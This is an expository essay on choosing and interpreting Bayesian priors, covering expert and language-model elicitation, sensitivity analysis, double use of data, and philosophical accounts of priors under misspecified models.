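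Ecologists use occupancy models to estimate the probability that a species lives at a site. *A comment on priors for Bayesian occupancy models* reviewed 16 articles that used the basic version of the model and found that nine had priors that were accidentally informative about this probability. In some, the normal prior on the log odds had a variance above 1,000,000, which puts more than 99% of its mass on probabilities below 1% or above 99%. Four more articles did not state the prior or described it only as uninformative, and three used priors that probably were uninformative.

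Bürkner and Vehtari show a similar failure when they switch from a linear model of reaction times to a linear model of the logarithms of those times. Under the old prior, which has a mean of 250 for the intercept, the typical simulated reaction time is e^250 milliseconds, a number with 109 digits. They change the mean to 5 and the standard deviation to 0.55, which corresponds to reaction times between about 50 and 440 milliseconds.

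Simulation often reminds analysts of knowledge they hadn't thought to use. Betancourt's *principled bayesian workflow* relies on this. The analyst works out what the model implies, compares those implications with what they already know, and revises the model if any are surprising. But *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports that many common plots used in such checks rest on assumptions and mislead when those assumptions fail.

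Simulating plausible data and predicting well are also separate criteria for a prior. Many statisticians give an unknown standard deviation a half-Cauchy prior, a distribution with a very long tail, and there are theoretical arguments that the long tail improves estimates. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt point out that with a scale of 1, this prior gives a probability of more than 1% to standard deviations above 50, which is unrealistic if the parameters are around 1 in size. They offer no formula for settling the conflict, but from experience they suggest a short-tailed half-normal prior for analysts who are confident of their scaling, and progressively longer tails for those who are less confident.

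### Asking experts

An analyst who does not know the subject well enough can consult experts. Oakley and O'Hagan's Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is a protocol for turning experts' knowledge into a distribution. A facilitator first goes through the evidence with the experts. Each expert then privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values of the quantity, then a median and quartiles. The experts compare answers, discuss the differences, and agree on what a rational and impartial observer would conclude after listening to them. The facilitator fits a distribution to the agreed figures, tells the experts what else it implies, and keeps a record of the discussion.

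Suppose the experts settle on a median response rate of 0.5 and quartiles of 0.425 and 0.575. The fitted prior is close to the sceptical Beta(10, 10). The facilitator might then ask whether they accept a 5% chance that the rate is above 0.68, and experts who don't can change their figures.

The order of the questions is meant to counter two known biases. People tend to anchor, staying too close to the first number they think of, and to be overconfident, giving ranges that are too narrow. If overconfident experts state half the spread they should, a prior worth 20 imaginary patients becomes one worth 83, and the posterior mean after seven of ten patients respond drops from 0.567 to 0.522. Gelman and colleagues add that experts usually find it easier to talk about things they can measure than about parameters, so the facilitator can also show them simulated data and ask what looks wrong.

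### Asking language models

Convening experts is slow, and since 2024 several groups have tried asking large language models for priors instead. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, inferred GPT-4's priors indirectly, with a method psychologists had used on people. They gave the model some data, asked for an estimate, used the estimate to produce new data, and repeated the cycle. Over many rounds, the estimates come to behave like draws from the prior. GPT-4's priors about proportions, causes and everyday quantities were qualitatively similar to those of human participants.

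Other researchers ask a language model for the distribution itself. In Huang's *LLM-Prior* (2025), a model translated verbal beliefs about a coin into Beta priors. For someone who was "quite confident" in a belief centred on 0.5, it gave Beta(5, 5). That is a legitimate prior, but it leaves a 20% chance that the coin's rate of heads is below 0.3 or above 0.7, and that person might well object. The translation therefore needs the same feedback that a SHELF facilitator gives.

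Riegler and Hellton (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, asked three models for priors for a study of heart disease and a study of concrete strength. They graded each prior by its distance from the distribution of the maximum likelihood estimate. The moderately informative priors were often too confident and agreed poorly with the data. This distance detects gross errors, but it is a doubtful measure of usefulness, because in a small study the estimate can be far from the truth, and a good prior would then disagree with it.

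Zou and Liu (2026) test usefulness more directly in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* They asked language models for a prior mean and standard deviation for each coefficient in a regression, fitted the regression to small samples, and measured its prediction errors on other cases. They compared these priors with strong conventional priors with means of zero. Because well-known data sets may have been in the models' training data, they also collected 1,434 sales of New York homes from May and June 2026, after the models' training ended. When the regression was fitted to 20 sales, the language model's prior reduced the typical prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best conventional prior. With 100 sales, the advantage disappeared.

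The models were evidently using the meaning of the descriptions. When Zou and Liu removed the variable names, the models returned prior means at or near zero. When they attached the descriptions to the wrong columns of the New York data, the priors followed the descriptions in all 20 shuffles. In three artificial problems from physics and economics, the model got the sign of every relevant effect right and gave irrelevant variables a mean of exactly zero, but it was less accurate about the sizes of the effects.

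On 18 further problems, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, the language model's prior clearly but modestly helped on six, reducing the error by 1.7% to 7.4%, and made little difference on eight. It made results worse on four, increasing the error by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four were artificial data sets whose descriptions did not match how the data were generated. All 18 tests used a small, cheap model, so a stronger one might do better.

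The models' stated uncertainty was unreliable. Depending on the data set, their 95% intervals contained between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one, because errors were highly correlated (0.92 to 0.99) across prompts, repeated runs and different companies' models. An analyst who treats the 20 answers as independent expert estimates, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, will combine them into a prior with a standard deviation of 0.11 centred on the same wrong value.

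Zou and Liu recommend using the data to decide how far to trust such a prior. One way is to mix it with a vague prior, weighting each by how well it predicts the observations. In all the further tests, this mixture did at most 7.5% worse than the best choice in hindsight. Newer systems such as *Distribird* (2026), in which language-model agents build priors from published papers, may supply better starting values, but their priors need the same safeguard.

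### Fitting the model and checking its predictions

Fitting a model can reveal a problem before the analyst looks at any estimate. Gelman and colleagues simulate data from a curve that is the sum of two declining exponentials, e^(−0.1x) + 0.8e^(−0.2x). Over the range of the data, this curve is nearly identical to the single exponential 1.8e^(−0.135x), so the fitting algorithm moves among many combinations of parameters that fit equally well. Normal priors with standard deviation 1 fix this, and they are reasonable here because the parameters are of that size. Gelman and colleagues warn against adjusting a model haphazardly until the software stops giving warnings, because the analyst may be adding information that nobody has.

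After fitting the model, the analyst simulates new data sets from the posterior and compares them with the real one. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes a model as misfitting if the observed data have features that would be very unlikely in the simulations. Analysts still have to choose which features to compare, and Gelman and colleagues know of no general way to choose them or to decide when a failure requires a change to the model. They look for checks likely to fail if the model would give wrong answers to the questions they care about.

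These posterior predictive checks are lenient because they test the model on the same data used to fit it. Cross-validation is stricter. The analyst leaves out one observation, fits the model to the rest, records the logarithm of the probability (or density) it gives to the missing observation, and adds up the results over all observations. In a version of the sleep model that gives each person a separate line, a few outliers inflated the noise estimate, which made the predictions for most measurements too wide. Replacing normal noise with Student-t noise raised the total by 40.8, with a standard error of 13.7, or about 33% more density on a typical left-out measurement. The problem was therefore the noise distribution rather than the prior, and no change to the prior would have worked as well.

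Cross-validation is rarely enough to choose between priors in small samples, where the prior matters most. For the ten-patient trial with seven responses, the total log score is −6.81 under the sceptical prior and −7.06 under the flat prior, where higher is better. Predicting a 50% chance of response for every patient scores −6.93. One more response would have reversed the ranking of the two priors, with totals of −6.21 under the sceptical prior and −5.96 under the flat prior.

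A better score may also make no practical difference. Gelman and colleagues describe a survey in Bangladesh that asked households with arsenic in their wells whether they would switch to a neighbour's well. One model predicted the answers clearly better than another because the weaker model predicted poorly for 10 to 15 households that had very high arsenic levels but did not switch. The researchers did not pursue the problem, because more elaborate models fitted better but led to the same recommendations.

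### Changing the prior deliberately

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst refits the model with other priors. *The Importance of Prior Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Statistics* stresses that the purpose is to learn how robust the original result is, not to replace the original prior. Turner and colleagues give the example of BIOSTEMI, a trial comparing two kinds of heart stent. Its prior put half the weight on the results of an earlier trial and half on a vague distribution, and the estimated failure rate with the new stent was 0.58 times the rate with the old one (95% interval 0.40 to 0.84). With vague priors alone, the ratio was 0.62 (0.40 to 0.96). The probability that the new stent was better dropped from 99.8% to 98.5%, which did not change the conclusion.

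It is less obvious which alternatives to try. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out that analysts usually try a few arbitrary ones, which may not reveal much.

Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, propose a standard set of alternative priors. They raise the prior density to a power α, which weakens the prior if α is below 1 and strengthens it if α is above 1. This divides a normal prior's standard deviation by √α and leaves its mean unchanged. It turns a Beta(a, b) prior into Beta(α(a − 1) + 1, α(b − 1) + 1). For the drug trial, α = 0.5 turns the sceptical prior into Beta(5.5, 5.5), and α = 2 turns it into Beta(19, 19). After seven responses in ten, the probability that the response rate exceeds 0.5 is 0.81 with the weaker prior, 0.77 with the original and 0.72 with the stronger one. The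 company with the 0.8 rule would go ahead with the weaker prior and stop with the other two, so its decision depends on how much weight it gives to the failures of earlier drugs.

The method takes little computation because it does not require refitting the model. Software represents the posterior by a few thousand simulated parameter values, and the analyst gives each value θ a weight of p(θ)^(α−1), where p is the prior density. Kallioinen and colleagues flag a parameter when a measure of how fast its posterior changes with α reaches 0.05. For a normal posterior, this means a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles.

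They scale the likelihood in the same way, which imitates having more or fewer observations. If scaling the prior changes the posterior but scaling the likelihood hardly does, the data contain little information about the parameter. If both change it, the prior and the data probably conflict. The method cannot test the effect of shifting a prior sideways without changing its shape. It also leaves a flat prior unchanged, since 1 to any power is 1, so a flat prior always passes, however unreasonable it is.

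One of their cases predicts body fat from thirteen simple measurements. They gave every coefficient a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Data simulated from this prior looked reasonable, and so did the estimates, but power-scaling flagged one coefficient, the one for the wrist. Wrist size has a variance of only 0.83, compared with 102.65 for the abdomen, so a centimetre of wrist corresponds to a much larger difference in build than a centimetre of abdomen. The same prior was therefore weak for the abdomen but tight for the wrist. After they rescaled the priors to the spread of each measurement, the wrist coefficient moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and the warning disappeared.

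Kallioinen and colleagues say the change was right because the original prior was unintentionally informative. If they had based that prior on real knowledge of wrists, they might have been right to keep it despite the warning.

### What published analyses report

Published papers seldom show how statisticians checked their priors. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* examined 37 articles. Of these, 27 gave some justification for the prior, but only 21 stated its actual values, and 11 reported a sensitivity analysis. Of the large trials that Turner and colleagues reviewed, 15 used at least one informative prior. Four of these reported results under alternative priors, and in three of the four the only alternatives were vague priors.

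*Calibrating Bayesian Inference* finds much the same in psychology, where researchers commonly rely on default priors and rarely link a prior to what they believe. In *All About That Bayes* (2026), a focus group of software engineering researchers, one participant said that most priors in the field are very conservative and uninformative, to avoid biasing the analysis. The occupancy models show that priors chosen for this reason can bias the analysis badly. The group also reported that reviewers no longer reject priors simply for being subjective.

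Analysts may run checks they don't report, so these figures are weak evidence about what they do in private. The figures matter more for a pragmatist than for a subjectivist, however. A subjectivist can defend a prior as an honest opinion, but a pragmatist defends it by saying it passed certain tests, and readers cannot assess that defence without seeing the tests. The *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* recommend that authors explain and justify the prior for every model.

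### Using the data twice

Critics object that the workflow breaks the basic rule of Bayesian inference, that a prior should describe what was known before the data. An analyst who revises the prior after seeing the data uses them twice, once to choose the prior and once to update it. In the extreme case, this is plainly wrong. If seven of ten patients respond and the analyst then picks Beta(7, 3) because it fits, the posterior is Beta(14, 6), as if there had been twenty patients. The probability that the response rate exceeds 0.5 becomes 0.97, compared with 0.89 under the flat prior.

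Milder revisions can also do damage. Suppose the company starts with the sceptical prior, gets a probability of 0.77 after seven responses, decides the prior was too harsh, and switches to the flat one, which gives 0.89. If it would do this every time, it will go ahead whenever seven or more patients respond, whereas it would need eight if it kept the sceptical prior. For a drug no better than the standard treatment, with a true response rate of 0.5, this raises the chance of going ahead from 5.5% to 17.2%.

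Defenders of the workflow correctly point out that simulating from the prior does not involve the observed data, so the analyst can repeat it any number of times without using the data twice. For later steps, they distinguish what prompts a revision from what justifies it. The wrist coefficient drew attention to a mistake about scale, but the correction was justified by the spread of the measurements and the intention to use a weak prior, neither of which depended on how wrists relate to body fat. D'Agostini uses the same distinction to defend revising a prior after a disturbing result, since the knowledge behind the revision predates the data.

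The distinction is sound, but analysts apply it to their own work and look harder for mistakes when they dislike a result. The company could no doubt find some fault in its sceptical prior after seven responses, but it probably would not have looked for one after nine. One test is whether the same fault would have led to the same revision if the results had gone the other way. Kallioinen and colleagues tell users not to keep adjusting a prior until the warnings stop, and *Bayesian hierarchical modeling* warns that choosing priors for their fit to the data can produce spurious results.

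Cross-validation reduces the problem because it scores each model on observations left out when fitting it. But an analyst who tries fifty priors and keeps the one with the best score has used the left-out observations to choose the prior. Testing the chosen prior on new data avoids the problem entirely, and regulators avoid much of it by asking companies to fix the prior in advance.

When neither is possible, the analyst can treat the revision as part of the method and simulate the whole procedure, as in the calculation for the company. This requires honestly stating the rule for revising the prior. If the company discloses that it drops the sceptical prior whenever seven patients respond, readers can calculate the 17.2%. If it reports only the flat prior and the final probability of 0.89, they cannot tell that it ever considered the sceptical prior.

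## What does a probability mean when every model is known to be false?

A prior that passes every check in the workflow still belongs to a model that the analyst does not believe. For example, a model may assume that reaction times lengthen by exactly the same amount on each day of a week of short sleep, which nobody thinks is true. If a prior states how strongly someone believes a hypothesis is true, then an analyst who spreads probability over the possible values of that daily increase is reporting beliefs that nobody holds. This is perhaps the strongest argument that priors in applied work do not represent belief in the truth of hypotheses.

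Suppose the candidate hypotheses are θ₁, …, θₘ, and background knowledge implies that each of them is false. The probability axioms give probability 1 to whatever background knowledge implies, so P(not θ₁) = 1. The probabilities of a hypothesis and its negation sum to 1, so P(θ₁) = 0, and the same goes for the other candidates. Statisticians nevertheless give the candidates positive probabilities that sum to 1. They can't switch to zeros, because that would exclude every hypothesis before they collected any data.

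Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, gives the example of tropical storms. A standard model relates a storm's lowest pressure X to its highest wind speed Y by

Y = α(1010 − X)ⁿ + ε,

where α and n are unknown numbers and ε is an error term. With α = 7 and n = 0.6, a pressure of 960 millibars goes with winds of about 73 knots, give or take the error. The formula rests on idealised assumptions that are physically impossible, so meteorologists know before they look at a single storm that no values of α and n are exactly right. Linguists who infer family trees of languages are in the same position, because a tree treats languages as splitting in an instant and staying separate ever after.

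The drug trial is a partial exception. If the patients are exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem implies a prior on p, and we can read p as the share of patients who would respond in the long run, whatever the reasons for each response. The theorem also applies to exchangeable measurements such as wind speeds, but the prior it implies is over all possible distributions. Restricting that prior to one convenient family requires a further assumption, which is usually false.

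### The best hypothesis, and odds

One way around the proof is to give positive probability to the claim that θ is the *best* hypothesis in the set, which may well be true. Vassend objects that this claim does not determine how probable the data are. The hypothesis α = 1 makes predictions about storms, but "α = 1 is the best value" makes none, so there is no likelihood to multiply the prior by in Bayes' theorem.

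Suppose an analyst's model allows only the response rates 0.5 and 0.7, but the analyst knows that the true rate is 0.55, 0.65 or 0.85. If the true rate were 0.7, each patient would respond with probability 0.7, whatever the others did. But if 0.7 is only the model's closest value to the true rate, the true rate could be 0.65 or 0.85. If these are equally probable, the first patient responds with probability 0.75, and a response raises the probability for the second patient to 0.763. Calculating these probabilities requires a distribution over the true rates, and an analyst who had that distribution would not need the false model.

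Another suggestion, from Morey, Romeijn and Rouder, is to state odds between models instead of probabilities. They say that models are neither true nor false, so a Bayesian who uses odds need not claim to have a true one. Vassend asks what odds of 5 to 1 could then mean. That is a fair question about prior odds, but it is less of a problem for the Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predicted the data, because one false model can predict better than another.

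### Aiming at the best-fitting value

Some statisticians have developed the idea of a best hypothesis further. Walker (2013), in *Bayesian inference with misspecified models*, accepts that a false model changes what the prior means, and aims to show that Bayes' theorem still applies. De Blasi and Walker (2013), in *Bayesian Estimation of the Discrepancy with Misspecified Parametric Models*, write that inference about the parameter of a false model "sounds hollow" until someone defines which value they want to learn. They choose the value θ₀ whose distribution is closest to the true one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(true density/model density) over data from the true distribution. Since θ₀ is a definite number even when the model is false, an analyst can have beliefs about it.

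In their test case, the true density on the interval from 0 to 1 is 2(1 − x), which falls in a straight line from 2 to 0. The model contains only exponential curves of the form θe^(−θx)/(1 − e^(−θ)). The closest curve has θ₀ ≈ 2.15 and falls from about 2.43 to 0.28, so it is visibly wrong at both ends. With 500 simulated observations, the posterior mean was 2.13, very close to θ₀.

They justify the use of Bayes' theorem with de Finetti's theorem, which covers any sequence of predictions that ignores the order of the data, even if the predictions are only guesses. De Blasi, in *Discussion on article "Bayesian inference with misspecified models" by Stephen G. Walker*, points out that the parameter then loses its meaning in de Finetti's theorem, as the quantity that the data would reveal in the long run if they followed the analyst's predictions. Walker instead takes the parameter to mean θ₀,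 and defends this with proofs that the posterior concentrates around θ₀ as data accumulate.

Vassend replies that Bayes' theorem does not combine this prior with the likelihood, because the two concern different things. The prior is the probability that a value is the closest to the truth, while the likelihood is the probability of the data if that value were true. Vassend adds that Walker is aware of the difficulty.

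The convergence proofs do not remove this difficulty, because a posterior can concentrate around the right value and still be too narrow. Kass's example had 49 observations and a model that fixed their standard deviation at 1. If the real standard deviation is 2, the closest distribution in the model still has the correct mean, but the model's 95% interval of ±2/7 contains that mean only about 68% of the time.

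Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, start without a likelihood. The analyst chooses a loss, a number that says how badly a parameter value θ fits an observation x, and the prior describes beliefs about the value with the smallest average loss. Their rule is

posterior(θ) ∝ exp(−w × loss(θ, x)) × prior(θ),

where w is a positive weight. They derive this form from two requirements. The posterior should balance the expected loss on the data against the distance from the prior, and updating on two observations in turn should give the same result as updating on both together. If the loss is −log f(x; θ), where f is a model's density, and w is 1, the rule is Bayes' theorem. If the loss is |θ − x|, the target is the median, and the analyst needs no model of the data at all. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*,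 a 2018 paper, notes that this couples the goals of an analysis to the updating of the parameter.

Vassend groups this proposal with Walker's, but the objection does not apply to it in the same form. The rule does not treat exp(−loss) as the probability of the data if θ were true, so there is no mismatched likelihood. The difficulty is instead in choosing the weight w. Suppose five patients respond to a drug for 2, 3, 4, 6 and 20 months. The loss, which is the sum of the distances from these times, is 21 for a median of 4 months and 23 for a median of 6. With a flat prior and w = 1, a median of 4 months is e², or about 7, times as probable as one of 6. If the clinic records the same times in days, the ratio is about e⁶⁰. Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways of setting w without requiring any of them. One is to make the posterior intervals match frequentist confidence intervals, which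 justifies the weight by its performance.

Even a well-calibrated belief about the best-fitting value may be about the wrong quantity. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) study situations where economists need the true value of a quantity to make a decision. In one of their examples, the analyst fits a logistic curve to the share of people who say yes at several values of x, but needs the share at two values with no data. Similarly, the curve that best fits the doses in a trial may be badly wrong at an untested dose.

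To separate model error from sampling error, Andrews and colleagues assume unlimited data and ask which priors would lead a Bayesian to accept the best-fitting value as the truth. Within the class they study, these priors treat the model's error as negligible, and even after the data have shown the model to be badly wrong, the Bayesian must still believe that the error is as small as the data allow. Slightly different priors can give very different results. Andrews and colleagues propose an interval centred on the best-fitting value that widens as the model's fit gets worse. Averaged over any prior in their class, this interval contains the true value as often as it should.

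### The prior as a testable assumption

Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, regard the prior as a regularisation device, like the penalty in ridge regression, and as a model assumption that the analyst can test by simulation. They do not interpret it as a belief. Most statisticians do not believe their models, they write, so a statistician's prior degree of belief in the whole set of hypotheses is "not 1 but 0".

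They reject a familiar picture of science in which the probability of one model rises as evidence accumulates, until a better model displaces it. When every model is false, the posterior after n observations behaves roughly like

prior(θ) × exp(−n(d(θ) − d*)),

where d(θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per observation between the truth and θ, and d* is the smallest divergence that any candidate attains. The posterior therefore concentrates on the closest candidates, but these may give poor values for the quantities that matter to the scientist, and even poor predictions.

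If two candidates are equally close to the truth, the posterior can swing between them forever. Suppose the true response rate is 0.5 and the model allows only 0.4 and 0.6. Each response multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Among 1,000 patients, a split of 516 responses to 484 failures is ordinary, and it turns even prior odds into odds of about 430,000 to 1 in favour of 0.6. Another trial could as easily favour 0.4 by the same margin. An analyst could see from the raw rate of 51.6% that neither value fits.

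Gelman and Shalizi illustrate their alternative with a study of American voters. The first model gave each state its own baseline of support for Republican presidential candidates but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the data against the fitted curves showed that this assumption was wrong. When the researchers let the effect of income vary by state, they found that the voting gap between rich and poor was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true. Bayesian methods helped by allowing them to fit such a detailed model, even with small samples from some states.

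Similarly, the usual model in a study of electoral redistricting assumed that redrawing the districts shifted partisan bias by a constant amount. But a graph showed that redrawing them mainly brought the bias closer to zero, whichever party the bias had favored.

This account explains how people learn from models they know to be false, but it explains less about a posterior probability from a model that has passed its checks. For Gelman and Shalizi, the 0.89 probability that the drug's response rate exceeds 0.5 follows from the assumptions, and the company's confidence in it should depend on how well those assumptions have done in checks. In a trial of ten patients, though, the checks provide little evidence about the prior.

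### Enlarging the model or calling it an approximation

Gelman and Shalizi quote the standard Bayesian reply from a textbook by Schervish: anyone who takes other hypotheses seriously should add them to the model and calculate again. The voting study did add hypotheses, and Gelman and Shalizi recommend doing so whenever a check fails, but they deny that this process can ever be completed. Even very flexible models assume, for instance, that observations are independent given the parameters, and statisticians choose the priors on such models because they make the mathematics tractable.

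Adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", is no better. Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, points out that if the model is highly idealised, the catch-all must receive practically all the probability, which leaves the hypotheses of interest at or near zero both before and after seeing the data. No one knows what data the catch-all predicts, either.

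Enlarging a model can also change what its parameters mean. When De Blasi and Walker multiplied their exponential curve by a flexible correction, the new model could reproduce the true density with any value of θ, given the right correction. The ordinary posterior mean of θ moved from 2.13 to 1.97, and the new value doesn't estimate anything in particular. They therefore kept the false model to learn about θ and used the larger one only to estimate the correction.

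The standard Bayesian does better to call the model an approximation. "The true curve lies within 5 knots of this one" can be true and have a positive probability. But many curves may lie within 5 knots of the truth, so these probabilities need not sum to 1 as a prior must. Another version, close to Yudkowsky's view of Bayes as a law, is that the simple model's posterior approximates the one that a vast, honestly specified model would give. That is a good defence when someone has fitted a larger model and found similar answers, but it is unsupported without such a comparison.

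### Supposing that the model holds

Sprenger interprets the probability of a hypothesis H as the degree of belief one would have in H on the supposition that some hypothesis in the model M describes the system fully and correctly. When a meteorologist gives probability 0.3 to a range of values of α, the 0.3 holds on the supposition that the formula is right, much like statements inside Kass's theoretical world. The meteorologist is not expressing an actual belief that the true α is in that range, or offering to bet on it.

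The usual definition of the probability of H given a model M is P(H and M)/P(M), which is 0/0 if M is certainly false. Sprenger therefore follows Ramsey in treating conditional belief as basic, formed by supposing the condition and reasoning from there. Everyone who supposes that a coin's tosses are independent and land heads 40% of the time should give two heads in a row a probability of 0.16, even if no real coin behaves like that.

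The supposition does not settle the prior in the same way. A meteorologist who supposes that the storm formula holds must still decide how probable each α would then be. Sprenger welcomes this, because the prior can come from personal opinion, maximum entropy or social convention. Predictions also remain hypothetical. Engineers who calculate a cannonball's path without air resistance know that they must correct the answer using judgement from outside the calculation, and Sprenger thinks that users of Bayesian models should do the same.

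Dethier (2023), in *Supposition and (Statistical) Models*, objects that there are two kinds of supposition. The first adds a claim to what we know. We know that Kennedy was shot, so if Oswald did not kill him, someone else did. The second may overwrite what we know. If Oswald *had not* killed Kennedy, perhaps nobody would have.

The two kinds can give the same evidence very different probabilities. If we suppose that humans are not responsible for climate change, we should expect signs of another cause of the warming we have observed, such as a large increase in the sun's output. If we instead imagine a world in which humans had not changed the climate, there would be no warming and no reason to expect those signs.

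We can suppose a model we know to be false only counterfactually, because adding it to our knowledge would produce a contradiction. Dethier argues that Sprenger's probabilities are then beliefs suited to a world that is not ours, and asks why they should bear on hypotheses about the actual world. Dethier also suggests that the objection may matter little if Sprenger's aim is modest, because we connect the probabilities to decisions through our knowledge of how a particular model relates to its target. A pragmatist can accept this, since judging how a model relates to its target is a way of judging where it will be useful.

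### Closest to the truth

Vassend proposes interpreting the probability of θ as the probability that θ is closest to the truth among the hypotheses considered, according to some measure of closeness. A hypothesis can be the closest even if all of them are false, so it can have positive probability. This interpretation agrees with the ordinary one when the model contains the truth and the measure ranks the truth above every other hypothesis.

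Vassend argues that Sprenger's reading is equivalent to the closeness-to-truth reading once someone specifies which imagined world to consider. Ranking hypotheses by closeness to the truth also ranks the possible worlds in which they hold, and vice versa. Sprenger calls the two approaches compatible but does not require this ranking, so his reading also allows priors chosen in other ways.

The proposal resembles the "best hypothesis" response that Vassend rejects. Vassend says the difference is that the probability still belongs to θ itself, as a more complicated attitude towards it, and not to a new claim about θ. This keeps the model's predictions available, but it does not explain why one should multiply the probability that θ is closest by the probability that the data would have if θ were true. Vassend concedes that the usual arguments for Bayes' theorem depend on the ordinary interpretation,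 and that other ways of updating may sometimes be better, so the proposal has much the same gap as Walker's account.

The choice of closeness measure affects the prior, and Vassend shows this using straight lines that approximate an unknown curve. Suppose the relevant storms have pressures from 960 down to 950 millibars. Meteorologists know that the wind speed is 70 knots at 960 millibars, and that each millibar drop below that adds between 0 and 1 knot. They also know that the true relation is not a straight line, but they want to approximate it with one.

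Someone designing a structure to withstand storms will care about a line's largest error. A line that rises 5 knots per millibar gains 50 knots over the range, while the true curve gains at most 10. The gap between them therefore changes by at least 40 knots across the range, so the error is at least 20 knots at one end or the other. A line that starts at 70 knots and rises 0.5 knots per millibar is never off by more than 5 knots. The steep line cannot be the closest, so its prior probability must be 0. A more careful argument rules out every slope above 1.

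If only the smallest error anywhere in the range matters, any line that crosses the curve counts as perfect. Suppose two lines start at 60 knots, 10 too low. The one that rises 5 knots per millibar reaches 110 at the other end, where the true speed is at most 80, so it must cross the curve. The one that rises 0.5 knots per millibar reaches only 65 and never crosses, so the same knowledge about storms now favours steep lines.

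The second measure is contrived and does not produce a proper prior. Every line through the known point, 70 knots at 960 millibars, is certain to have zero error there, so infinitely many lines would each have probability 1 of being closest. The contrast is smaller between measures that each pick out a single line. If the wind speed stays at 70 knots down to 952 millibars and then rises by 1 knot per millibar, the line with the smallest maximum error has a slope of 0.2, and the line with the smallest average squared error has a slope of about 0.1. Someone who expected a curve of that shape would centre the prior on a different slope for each measure.

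## Should the purpose of an analysis change the prior?

Vassend's *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* allows two people who know the same facts about storms to assign different priors to the slope of a straight line if their purposes call for different measures of closeness to the truth. Most Bayesians would reject this because they hold that people's purposes should affect only how they act on their probabilities.

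### Purposes belong in the utilities

The statistician Dennis Lindley, of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, put this view most plainly. Lindley (1977), in *The Distinction between Inference and Decision*, separates two steps. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior for an unknown quantity θ. The decision maker then assigns a utility u(d, θ) to each available decision d for each value of θ, and chooses the d that maximises

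∫ u(d, θ) × posterior(θ) dθ.

The utilities vary from problem to problem, but every decision that depends on θ needs the same posterior.

With a flat prior, seven responses in ten give a Beta(8, 4) posterior. If a journal wants a single figure for the response rate, the best one to report depends on the loss. If the loss is the square of the error, the expected loss from reporting r is the posterior variance plus (0.667 − r)², so the analyst should report the mean, 0.667. If the loss is the size of the error, the best figure is the median, 0.676. If the analyst gains only by naming the rate almost exactly, the best figure is the most probable value, 0.70. The three figures differ because the losses differ, while the opinion about the drug stays the same. For Lindley, the question of whether to estimate by the mean or the median "does not arise", since the posterior already contains the answer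 to every question of inference.

The company's 0.8 rule also reflects a purpose. It is the right rule if wrongly continuing development costs four times as much as wrongly stopping. If it cost nine times as much, the threshold would be 0.9 and the company would stop, even though the probability under the flat prior would still be 0.89.

Jaynes (1968) keeps the same division in *Prior Probabilities*, and it makes the choice of prior more pressing. He points out that once an analyst has fixed the model, the loss and the data, only the prior is left to decide among the admissible decisions, meaning those for which no alternative does at least as well for every parameter value and better for some. If the loss already accounts for the purpose of the analysis, the prior should contain only information.

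Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, notes that the best decision depends on the utility and the prior only through their product, so an observer could not separate the two by watching a coherent person's decisions. Suppose the analyst keeps the flat prior but multiplies the squared error by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which makes errors near 0 and 1 more serious. The best estimate is then the mean of Beta(7.5, 3.5), or 0.682. An analyst with Jeffreys' prior and ordinary squared error would report the same number. For a single decision, then, changing the loss has the same effect as changing the prior.

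Lindley argues for keeping probability separate from utility because people want to understand the world without reference to any action, and because they need to tell each other what they have learned. One of his examples is a published figure for the risk of a 1,000-mile flight, which multiplies the chance of harm by its seriousness. An elderly passenger, who may develop circulatory problems in a cramped seat, would want to raise the chance of harm. A healthy executive might accept the accident rate but value the trip differently because of an important meeting. Neither can adjust a figure that gives only the product. Lindley would also have juries state a probability of guilt and leave judges to combine it with the merits of each sentence. Similarly, a clinic that received the figure 0.682 without explanation could not tell whether the analyst knew something about the drug or merely disliked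 errors near the extremes.

### Two goals and two measures

Vassend (2017), in *Goals and the Informativeness of Prior Probabilities*, considers someone who must construct probabilities from background information. Many objective Bayesians tell this person to choose the least opinionated distribution that agrees with the information. Vassend argues that how opinionated a distribution is depends on the goal.

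If the goal is to learn which hypothesis is true, all that matters is the probability one gives to the true hypothesis. The logarithmic scoring rule reflects this, with a penalty of −log(that probability). Among rules that depend only on that probability, it is the only one that is strictly proper, which means that a person whose probabilities are b minimizes their expected penalty only by reporting b.

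Now suppose the hypotheses are only tools for predicting something else. In Vassend's example, someone uses hypotheses about barometric pressure to forecast rain before a long walk. The forecast is an average over all the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, so the probabilities of the false ones matter too. Vassend therefore recommends the quadratic rule, which adds up the squared differences between each hypothesis's probability and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false).

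Vassend counts the false hypotheses because some of them predict well, but the quadratic rule fits this reason only loosely, since it ignores how well they predict. If the true pressure is 1,000 millibars, a probability of 0.4 on 999 adds the same penalty as a probability of 0.4 on 950.

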